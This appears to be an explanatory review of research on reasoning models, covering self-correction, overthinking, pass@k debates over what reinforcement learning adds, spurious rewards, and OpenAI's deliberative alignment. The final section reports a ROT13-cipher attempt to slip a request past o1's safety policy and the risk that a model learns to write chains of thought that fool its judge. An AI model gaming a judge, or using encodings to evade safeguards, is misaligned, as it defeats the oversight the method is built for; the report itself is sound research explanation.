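*T*ᵢ is the number of tokens in a response, and *T̂*ᵢ is the number up to the end of its first correct thought. If a response has no correct thought, the two are equal and the response adds zero to the score. In the ellipse example, the first thought ended after 411 of 7,681 tokens, so the score is 1 − 411/7,681 = 0.946. R1's average score was 0.37 on AIME 2024 and 0.65 on the hardest MATH problems.

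More than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one thought that the judges called correct. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the judges wrongly approved about 18% of incorrect thoughts in a test on 90 AIME problems. If such errors are independent, a response with six thoughts, all incorrect, has a 70% chance that the judges approve at least one of them.

Testing the remedy gives better evidence, because it involves changing the behaviour and measuring the effect. Without changing the model, the software lowers the scores of words such as "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each thought, which cuts the odds of picking each such word next about twentyfold.

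| Model on AIME 2024 | Normal (%) | With the penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 38.3 | 44.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.4 | 64.1 |
| R1 | 73.8 | 74.8 |

QwQ gained almost six points, so it had been failing some problems by abandoning ideas too early. R1 used fewer than half as many switching words under the penalty but gained only one point, which suggests that most of its switches did little harm or good. Asking R1 in the prompt to finish every idea lowered its score to 72.4%. Picking the shortest of 16 responses was simpler and helped far more, because wrong chains tend to be long. It raised R1's score to 83.2%, compared with 79.7% for a majority vote over the same number.

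### Does a change of approach help?

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of approach in more than a million chains of thought. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on maths, cryptic crosswords and a sliding-block puzzle, and saved copies throughout training. GPT-4o judged whether each chain contained a real shift in strategy. Only 6.3% did, and shifts did not become more useful as training went on. On maths, the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model was right 14.4% of the time when it changed approach and 32.7% when it didn't.

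Hard problems cause both shifts and failures, which explains part of that 18-point difference. When the researchers compared attempts at the same problem, the difference shrank to about 8 points. Even then, a shift may be a sign that an attempt has already gone wrong rather than the reason it fails.

The study also reports that R1 was less accurate after a shift, at 20.4% compared with 54.3% without one. But R1 scored 97.3% on the same 500 problems in DeepSeek's own tests, so something in the study's set-up, perhaps a limit on length, must have lowered its scores. The study's figures for R1 are therefore weak evidence of how it normally reasons.

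In a second experiment, the researchers ran the 1.5-billion-weight model again and prompted self-correction with the cue "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy on maths rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, as 50,574 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong.

However, the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. It corrected 23% of its wrong answers and made 23% of its right ones wrong, so the cue did not help it tell them apart. At those rates, a model that is right more than half the time would lose accuracy by reconsidering. This would fit the earlier finding that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did worse on grade-school maths after reviewing their answers.

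### Rechecking an answer that is already right

The opposite failure is overthinking, which *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) describes as using thinking tokens that bring little or no gain, especially on simple questions.

Kang and colleagues give the most detailed account of how models use those tokens. They collected 3,427 rollouts from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems, and counted everything after the first stated answer as reflection. More than 90% of reflections either kept the same answer or replaced one wrong answer with another. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

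The largest model they tested was R1-0528, an update of R1:

| R1-0528 | First answer right (%) | Final answer right (%) | Tokens up to first answer | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 9,232 | 3,450 |
| AIME 2025 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 11,823 | 3,558 |
| AMC | 96.4 | 95.8 | 6,065 | 3,267 |
| Olympiad Bench | 78.4 | 82.6 | 6,586 | 3,100 |
| MATH-500 | 95.2 | 98.4 | 2,241 | 2,194 |

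On MATH-500, the easiest set, R1-0528 generated half its tokens after its first answer. It stated an answer 6.3 times per problem, compared with 3.0 times on AIME 2025. The researchers conclude that the amount of reflection is poorly matched to the difficulty of the problem.

The paper's figures also allow a more favorable reading. When a model's first answer is right 95% of the time, almost all of its reflection will confirm that answer. On MATH-500, reflection cut R1-0528's wrong answers from 4.8% to 1.6%, a reduction of two-thirds. All eight models gained more from reflection on MATH-500 than on AIME 2024. Reflection seems to help when the model can solve the problem but has made a mistake, and to do almost nothing when the problem is too hard for it. Some of the difference may be noise, since the program that finds the answers also makes mistakes.

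The researchers then tested removing the reflection by using a small detector model to stop Qwen3-8B's chain at the first answer. This saved 30% of the tokens, and average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. On MATH-500 it saved half the tokens, but the error rate rose from 2.6% to 5.6%. Another small model, which predicts from the question whether reflection is likely to help, gave a slightly better tradeoff, with 24.5% fewer tokens and an average accuracy of 81.8%.

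*OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) measures overthinking and underthinking with a single score. The score is the harmonic mean of a model's result on easy questions, where thinking tokens count against it, and its accuracy on hard ones, so a poor result on either part keeps the score low. GPT-4o got 95.3 on the easy part, 9.8 on the hard part and 17.8 overall. Magistral Small, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, got only 11.2 overall. It was also the most repetitive model in *First Try Matters*, stating an answer more than nine times per MATH-500 problem.

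### What training improves

The same method can show whether reinforcement learning makes a model better at correcting its answers or at getting them right the first time. Kang and colleagues compared two open models before and after this training. In the model with 7 billion weights, the accuracy of the first answer rose by 7.7 points and the gain from reflection rose by 0.1 points. In the model with 32 billion weights, they rose by 4.6 and 0.3 points.

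The models may still have learned to recover from mistakes. On hard problems, a model usually states its first answer late in the chain, and any mistake it fixes before then counts towards a correct first answer. On AIME 2025, R1-0528 wrote almost 12,000 tokens before it gave any answer, and most useful backtracking may happen in those tokens.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measures how often a model still gets the right answer when there is at least one detected failure anywhere in its chain. On benchmarks that reward step-by-step work, reasoning models recovered two to three times as often as ordinary chat models. On two other benchmarks, the reasoning models' advantage came from making fewer errors, and on LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, the chat models recovered more often.

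It is less clear whether training on examples of self-correction helps. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on solutions to the same 6,000 problems, and varied the share of solutions that contained a corrected answer from none to all. Neither accuracy nor the chance of fixing a wrong answer changed much. Training on solutions with more reflection of any kind did help, but almost entirely by improving the first answer. The researchers suggest that such solutions show the model several ways to reach the same result.

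*Reflective Recovery* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. Its method trains R1-Distill models with 7 and 14 billion weights to recover from their own mistakes. It beat fine-tuning on correct responses alone, and the advantage grew with more data. The results may differ because these models could already reason at length, while Kang and colleagues started from chat models and used another model's corrections.

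### Inserting an error

A model's natural mistakes tend to occur on hard problems, so it is difficult to separate the effect of a mistake from the effect of the problem's difficulty. Researchers can avoid this by inserting a mistake into the chain of thought and letting the model continue.

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took R1-Distill models of 7 to 70 billion weights and began their chains of thought with bad reasoning, such as a wrong solution or a solution to an unrelated question. The larger models were almost always right when asked whether the unrelated text addressed the question. But when the same text opened their own chain of thought, accuracy fell sharply, by 92% of its normal level in the worst case.

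The researchers read 30 cases where the largest model failed when given a short, unrelated opening. In 28, the model carried on with the wrong question. In 29, it stopped to reconsider, but only to check a detail within its current line of reasoning. Counting reflective words would have scored nearly all of these as self-correction.

When the inserted text was a complete wrong solution, ending it with "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points, but the models still reached at most about half their normal accuracy. When the inserted text was a short, unrelated opening, larger models did no better, and the smallest scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Two other families of reasoning models showed a similar pattern.

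A whole page of wrong reasoning is a severe test. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed a single step in solutions that had led to the right answer, cut off everything after it, and had the model continue. The table gives the share of cases that then ended in a wrong answer:

| Model | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) | BIG-Bench Hard, difficult reasoning tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
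| Gemma-2-9B (chat model) | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (chat model) | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

Errors misled the chat models more often on harder tasks. Changing a number misled Gemma in 3.9% of cases on grade-school problems and in 64.5% on longer arithmetic. R1-Distill resisted errors far better on the two harder benchmarks, as one would expect if its training had taught it to check. But the researchers put the error into the written solution that follows its chain of thought, and the chain of thought may already have contained the right answer. R1-Distill also solved only 38.5% of the GSM8K problems in this set-up, a very low score for a model that gets 92.8% on the harder MATH-500 in DeepSeek's tests.

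Models often recover from an error silently, without correcting it in their chain of thought. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into the chains of three R1-Distill models. On GSM8K problems, the models reached the right final answer without correcting the error in the chain in 55% to 78% of cases, and corrected it openly in fewer than 6%. But Qwen3-4B recovered openly in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH-500. In a silent recovery, the model may have detected the error, or it may only have ignored the chain and solved an easy problem again. Jia and Mu had so much trouble distinguishing ignored errors from corrected ones that the share of cases classed as silent ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions they gave the judge.

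To recover from an error, a model must notice it and then repair it. In experiments on four ordinary chat models, *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) found that noticing was the main obstacle. Inserting an expression of doubt at the right place steered the models away from a wrong line of reasoning. But the models were also weak at repair, solving fewer than 40% of problems even when told where the error was.

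A model's internal activations do contain some information about its errors. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a simple classifier on these activations to predict whether a chain would end in the right answer. It scored 0.95, and 0.85 for R1, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only the text scored 0.59, and the model rated its confidence in wrong chains at 4.55 out of 5. But the researchers could not use the internal signal to fix the errors. The classifier trained on activations already scored 0.79 after the first reasoning step, before most mistakes can have happened, so the signal may partly reflect how hard the question is for the model.

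### Cutting the chain short

If a model has settled on its answer before it starts to reason, no correction in the chain can matter. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested for this by cutting the chain after every token and making the model answer at once. Their measure is

$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

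Here *p*ₖ is the probability that the model gives its final answer after the first *k* of *T* tokens, *p*_T is the same probability after the full chain, and JS measures how far apart the two are. A value near zero means the rest of the chain made almost no difference.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with an outcome reward on 40 puzzle-like tasks. The measured influence of the chain of thought on the answer fell on 19 of them, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. It rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Where the chain had little influence, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so the chain gains influence only if the task needs it. A small amount of fine-tuning on good reasoning beforehand restored the chain's influence. Adding a reward for that influence also restored it, without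 reducing accuracy.

These were small chat models, tested on tasks that, unlike AIME problems, they could often learn without reasoning. Jia and Mu's chat models likewise relied on the written steps more as tasks got harder. DeepSeek's early attempts with small models failed, so it recommends using larger ones to test what reinforcement learning can do. Tests on the largest models are also harder to run. Yang and colleagues could not insert errors into the reasoning of o1 or Claude Sonnet 3.7, because the developers offer these models only through their own interfaces.

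## Does the training create new reasoning ability or select what was already there?

Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%, but both figures are for single answers. If a base model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, that problem adds almost nothing to its pass@1, even though the model can already produce the solution. To find such problems, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*,

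$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* = 0.01, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or 92%. Training that raises *p* to 0.8 makes pass@1 eighty times as high but adds only 8 points to pass@256. Such training may only have made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

Across a whole benchmark, training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems on a single attempt. Training raises that chance to 80% on 70 of them and cuts it to zero on the other 30. Pass@1 rises from 1% to 56%, but pass@256 falls from 92% to 70%. The base model scores higher from about 120 attempts onward.

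### Where the base model overtakes

The best-known study of these curves is by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on three kinds of task:

| Task | Starting models | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion weights), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, Olympiad Bench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
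| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Problems with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

The largest *k* was 128 on the easier maths benchmarks and 1,024 on AIME and AMC. Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples.

With one attempt per problem (*k* = 1), the trained models led. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every maths benchmark, and the results for programming and images followed the same pattern. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at *k* = 128. Two of the strongest openly available trained models, including the one from the *DAPO* team, began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but still fell behind as *k* increased.

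The base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On one set of LiveCodeBench problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what the trained model can reason about, and that reinforcement learning mainly reduces the number of attempts needed.

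They also followed Qwen2.5-7B through a longer GRPO run on 2,000 competition problems:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 (%) | Training problems, pass@256 (%) | New problems, pass@1 (%) | New problems, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

At step 150, pass@256 had dropped by less than a point. With three of the five other algorithms in the study, pass@256 on new problems was equal to the base model's or slightly higher. The evidence that base models catch up is therefore stronger than the evidence that training makes problems unsolvable. By step 450, the model had trained on the same 2,000 problems about 29 times. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on those problems but by only 3 on new ones, so part of the later decline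 in pass@256 may come from training too long on too few problems.

The pattern also appears in newer models. *What Broke & Why* reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%, which would be a difference of one problem on a 30-question test.

### Why training might narrow the range

GRPO can strengthen only what the model happens to write, and the model learns nothing from a group with no correct rollout. Yue and colleagues add that a rollout very different from what the base model tends to write is usually nonsense and earns no reward. The base model's tendencies make learning possible but also keep the search close to what the model already does.

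Training can also make rare solutions rarer. Suppose a model uses a standard method in 99 of 100 attempts and an unusual one in the other. If the standard method solves most of the training problems, training will make it more common on all problems, including those where it fails. If the unusual method falls to one attempt in 2,000, pass@256 on a problem that only this method can solve drops from 92% to 12%.

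The loss of variety explains only part of the gap. Yue and colleagues made the trained model choose its tokens more randomly, until its responses varied as much as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Sampling 32 rollouts per problem during training, rather than 8, also helped a little, as one would expect if the smaller samples missed rare successes.

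### Lucky answers

A right answer can follow from bad reasoning, and with enough attempts this happens often. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model's guesses are better than random, so its chance of a lucky right answer is higher still.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore used a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the *DAPO* team's trained version of it, and used a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to check each chain several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model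 stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every *k* up to 1,024. The gap was especially wide on AIME 2025, which took place after the base model was trained.

The trained model had a smaller lead on other benchmarks. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts. Training did not improve results on Minerva, perhaps because many of its questions are about physics, while the *DAPO* training set contained only maths problems with whole-number answers.

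Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read some of the chains themselves. On GSM8K, they checked the problems that each model solved, but in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had 25 such problems, and it produced at least one valid chain for 24 of them. On AIME 2024, they removed problems that were easy to guess and examined the hardest of the rest. The base model had a valid chain for five of the six problems they could judge. These samples are small, but guessing can't explain the programming results, because a solution has to pass a set of tests. The other study checked chains with a model that sometimes contradicts itself, although the researchers confirmed some of its hardest judgements by hand.

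Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours sound reasoning under a mild condition. Let α be the chance that a sound chain ends in the right answer, β the chance that a flawed one does, and *c* the share of chains that are sound. In a large group, the average advantages are

$$A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{flawed}} = \frac{-c\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

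where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If a fifth of the chains are sound, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, sound chains get +1.46 on average and flawed ones −0.36. Training makes sound chains more common whenever α is larger than β. But if no chain is sound, there is nothing to strengthen. The theorem explains why the trained model reasons better, but it leaves open whether it can learn reasoning that the base model would never produce.

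### Longer training and harder problems

Another reply is that the experiments stopped too early. Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve. According to Wen and colleagues, they found new patterns of reasoning but acknowledged some loss in pass@k. The *ProRL* team suspected that earlier experiments had covered a single subject, such as maths, and had ended before the model could explore. The decline over 450 steps does not refute this, because that run repeated a small set of maths problems. Another team, which trained AceReason-Nemotron on maths and code, reported higher pass@k for k up to 1,024 and a lasting lead on LiveCodeBench, where lucky guesses are unlikely.

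Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, instead changed which problems the model practises on. They first sampled up to 256 answers to each training problem to find which problems the model could barely solve and which it could not solve at all. A stronger model then wrote solutions to 20 problems close to that border, ten on either side. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these solutions, ran ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the whole process twice.

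Training with the curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, across five models of 7 or 8 billion weights and three maths benchmarks. GRPO without the curriculum lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models had failed all 256 attempts on a total of 538 problems. After the curriculum, they solved 226 of these, but no longer solved 38 others that they had solved before.

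The starting scores make the size of the gain hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the model that checked AIME solutions for Wen and colleagues, began with a pass@1 of 15.2% on MATH-500. When a reasoning model scores that low on this benchmark, something in the set-up is probably limiting it, such as a short cap on response length, and training may partly have taught the models to cope with that limit. The average for ordinary GRPO also hides large differences. GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, a larger gain than the curriculum produced, but it lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's pass@256 on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%.

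The curriculum also combines reinforcement learning with a few solutions from the teacher. These contain reasoning that the model might never have produced, and reinforcement learning then makes that reasoning reliable.

### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, the teacher model supplies all of the reasoning. DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B. Reinforcement learning from the base model brought it to 47% on AIME 2024, while fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples made with R1 brought it to 72.6%. The *DAPO* team's later changes raised the reinforcement learning result to 50%. Wang and colleagues measured a lower score for the distilled model, 61.4%, in their study of underthinking, but that is still well above both reinforcement learning results.

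Wen and colleagues suggest that the 32-billion-parameter base model rarely reasons soundly and often reaches right answers through faulty reasoning, so rewarding only its final answers gives it a poor training signal. Distillation avoids this problem by training the model on sound chains of reasoning.

Distillation also seems to extend what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues compared two models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one distilled from R1 and one trained directly with reinforcement learning. The distilled model's pass@k curve was well above the base model's at every *k*. They see this as a basic difference between the methods, since distillation brings in reasoning from a teacher model, while reinforcement learning has to work with the model's own samples.

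But R1 itself learned through reinforcement learning, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which is about twenty times as large as Qwen2.5-32B. The comparison shows that a small model learns more from R1's solutions than from its own attempts. Neither experiment sampled DeepSeek-V3-Base at large *k*, so they don't show whether it could already produce R1's solutions.

### Rewards that carry no information

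If training mainly brings out what a model can already do, it might not need correct rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under a series of worse and worse rewards:

| What earns the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
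| Nothing: each response has a 50% chance of a reward | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format, a box | 13.8 |

The random reward can't teach the model anything about mathematics. Yet it brought almost three-quarters of the gain from correct answers.

The effect depended heavily on the model, and also on the test. Meta's Llama models and OLMo2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly stayed the same or got worse with the random reward. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

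Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of working through problems by writing Python code, although it cannot run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it did not. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share of responses with code from 65% to over 90%. They attribute the increase to clipping, which can favour whatever the model already tends to do.

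Later studies disagree about this explanation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the model had seen the test. When they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it wrote the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark published after the Qwen model, the Qwen model's rate was zero. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, even beyond what the researchers took to be the base model's ceiling, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, identified a group of components in Qwen models that retrieves memorised answers after training with such rewards.

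Memorised answers don't explain every gain from random rewards. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) also found such gains in Llama models, and calculated that the effect of clipping is too small to teach the model anything. They suggest that random rewards do less harm to a strong model because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested that idea with two saved copies of OLMo2. One came from the end of pretraining, and the other from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage that uses more carefully chosen, task-focused text. Both copies learned from the same rollouts with the same random rewards. On newly generated arithmetic problems, the earlier copy gained an average of 0.6 or 2.9 points, depending on which copy had written the rollouts, and the later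 one gained 4.5 or 13.7. The later copy's best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%, an unusually large gain.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a maths problem, a copy of the model that started at 20.5% reached 68.5% in its best run. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. Something in the training made skills from the model's earlier stages easier to use, since it was evidently not learning arithmetic from meaningless questions and random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the earlier explanations, describes the question as open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

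Some of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning comes from how the model formats its answer. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) examined four 7-billion-parameter models that had trained on maths and then improved on multiple-choice questions in other subjects. Common scoring programs look first for a boxed answer, so they often missed correct letters that the base models had written in a sentence. With these programs, the measured accuracy gain averaged 22.5 points. When one program read answers in either form, the gain was 4.0 points. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a different method, almost none of the gain came from the format.

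### When each side is right

None of these studies can establish what the base model had already learned, because its training text is too large and mostly secret. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models with 100 million weights from scratch on artificial arithmetic word problems. The base models were trained only on problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then trained them with GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges, the easiest with 7 to 10 operations and the hardest with 17 to 20. A program counted a response as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky answers.

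On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whatever problems the model was trained on. Yue and colleagues had found the same pattern. On longer problems, the result depended on the training set. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42%. The benefit extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. Training on problems that were too easy or far too hard did not produce the same gains.

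The base model also needed some earlier training on the story's setting. In a second experiment, the researchers varied how much of its training text used a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, in problems with only two operations. When these problems made up 0.1% of the text or less, reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to the new setting. At 1%, the skills carried over even to problems with 20 operations.

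So reinforcement learning can make a model solve problems it could not solve before, by combining steps it already knows into longer chains than it has seen, though it did not supply the steps themselves. On this account, the two sides mostly studied different problems. School and competition maths are common on the web, so a base model's training data probably included most of the methods needed for GSM8K or MATH-500, and reinforcement learning can do little more than make the model use them reliably. Gains in pass@k are more likely on problems just beyond those covered in the base model's training.

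Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing training problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves when given many attempts, much as the curriculum method does. They also found that, with the same total compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning gave better results on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. It is uncertain how far any of this holds for models thousands of times larger, which learn from ordinary text. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still calls it a matter of debate whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities.

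The mathematical proofs that AI models produced in 2026 do not show whether training created new reasoning ability or made existing ability easier to reach. Some of them resolved questions that had been open for decades, so the models could not have memorised the solutions. But a base model might also write such a proof once in a million attempts, and a developer with a reliable proof checker can search through that many. To find out, researchers would have to compare the models before and after reinforcement learning, and the developers have not published how they trained them.

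## How is a reasoning model taught to apply safety rules?

OpenAI trained o1 and its successors to apply its written safety rules in a separate course of training called deliberative alignment, because rewards for correct answers in maths and programming do not teach a model which requests to refuse. The models learned the rules and practised reasoning about them before answering.

Earlier models complied with some harmful requests and refused many harmless ones. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the post that introduced the method, links these errors to two weaknesses. The models had to answer at once, however complicated the request, and they had to infer the safety rules from large numbers of labelled examples because they had never been given the rules themselves.

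A model that learns this way can pick up the wrong rule. If most training requests that mention bombs should be refused, the model might refuse to discuss the history of bomb disposal, yet help someone make an explosive that never came up in training.

### The training, step by step

The safety rules are written down in a safety specification. According to *Inside Deliberative Alignment*, Rodriguez's summary of OpenAI's paper, the specification has a content policy for each of several categories, such as harassment, self-harm and illicit behaviour. Each policy defines its terms and sets out when the model should comply, refuse, or give a "safe completion", a response that helps within limits. Style guidelines cover how to word each kind of response. The whole specification is too long to show the model every time, so OpenAI made a version for each category that gives that category's rules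 in full and summarises the rest.

OpenAI began with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It gave this model conversations that ended in a possibly unsafe request, together with the specification for the relevant category. It instructed the model to analyse the request, cite the passages that applied, decide what kind of response to give, and write it. This produced responses whose chains of thought quoted and applied the rules.

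Next, a second reasoning model, the judge, scored the responses, and OpenAI kept only the best. It then deleted the specification from the prompts and fine-tuned the original model on what remained. If *x* is the request, *s* the specification, *c* the chain of thought and *y* the answer, the two steps are

$$(c, y) \sim G(\cdot \mid s, x), \qquad \text{then minimise } -\log p_\theta(c, y \mid x)$$

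where *G* is the helpful model and θ stands for the weights under training. The specification appears in the first step but not in the second. The model still has to predict a chain of thought that refers to the rules, and it can do so reliably only if its weights come to store them. This technique is called context distillation, because it moves information from the prompt into the weights. It also spares the finished model from reading pages of policy before every answer.

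The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers safety-related requests from its memory of the rules, and the judge, which still has the specification in its prompt, supplies the reward.

When the judge filters the fine-tuning data, it receives the request, the rules, the chain of thought and the answer. Rodriguez explains that OpenAI hides the chain of thought from the judge during reinforcement learning. Rewarding good-looking reasoning could teach the model to write chains of thought that the judge scores highly while its answers remain unsafe.

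No person writes or labels responses in this process. OpenAI presents that as an advantage, since fewer people will be qualified to label responses as models become more capable. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *On Deliberative Alignment* that because a model's own judgement determines what it learns, a mistake in the initial set-up could grow with training. People do check the results afterwards, but he thinks they will catch only the kinds of problem they could already recognise.

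The filter seems to matter less than the other steps. A pseudonymous forum commenter who has tried the method, williawa, found that unfiltered chains of thought mentioned the relevant rules 80–90% of the time, and that a model trained on them did so about as often. Filtering made more difference when the model was trained on single requests and tested on longer conversations, where it mentioned the relevant rules perhaps 50% of the time without filtering and 90% with it. These figures are informal and come from one person.

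### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user writes that their car disappeared from the driveway overnight, though they still have both keys. They ask how thieves do this and how to protect their next car. The following chain of thought is invented, but it follows the pattern that the training rewards.

The model first identifies the request as being about theft, so the policy on illicit behaviour applies. It recalls that it must refuse to give advice or instructions for wrongdoing, then compares the request with that rule. The user describes being a victim and wants to prevent another theft. A general explanation would help with that, but a list of equipment and settings would help only a thief. The model therefore answers only in part. It explains that thieves can relay the signal from a key inside the house to the car outside, and suggests keeping the keys in a pouch that blocks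 the signal, but gives no details of the relay device. If the user had asked how to take a neighbour's car, the model would have refused under the same rule.

In a real example from OpenAI, a user sent o1 a request in ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, and told it to respond without printing the decoded text. The user wanted an untraceable way to take payments for a pornographic website, so that the police could not find the owner. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the message and considered that running such a site might be legal. It then noted that hiding from the police suggested wrongdoing, concluded that the user was using the cipher to get around the policy, and refused.

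Once the chain of thought contains a judgement such as "This asks for help with a crime", the model is more likely to refuse. *RAPO* (2026) describes such judgements as context that the model uses to decide how to treat the original request. On this account, the method should fail when a request is complex and the chain of thought is long but contains little reasoning about safety. The chain of thought may also have less influence than it appears to. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that models often remained strongly biased towards their initial decision, even when parts of the reasoning looked like real deliberation.

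### Learning the rules or learning from labels

Earlier safety training used written rules too, but only to produce labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the people who compare responses usually have guidelines to follow. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model does the comparing with the help of written principles. OpenAI draws the contrast roughly like this:

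| Method | Who or what applies the rules in training | What the model learns from | Reasoning about the rules before answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People | Their preferences | No |
| Constitutional AI | A language model | That model's labels | No |
| Deliberative alignment | The model itself, then a judge | Chains of thought that cite the rules, then the judge's scores | Yes |

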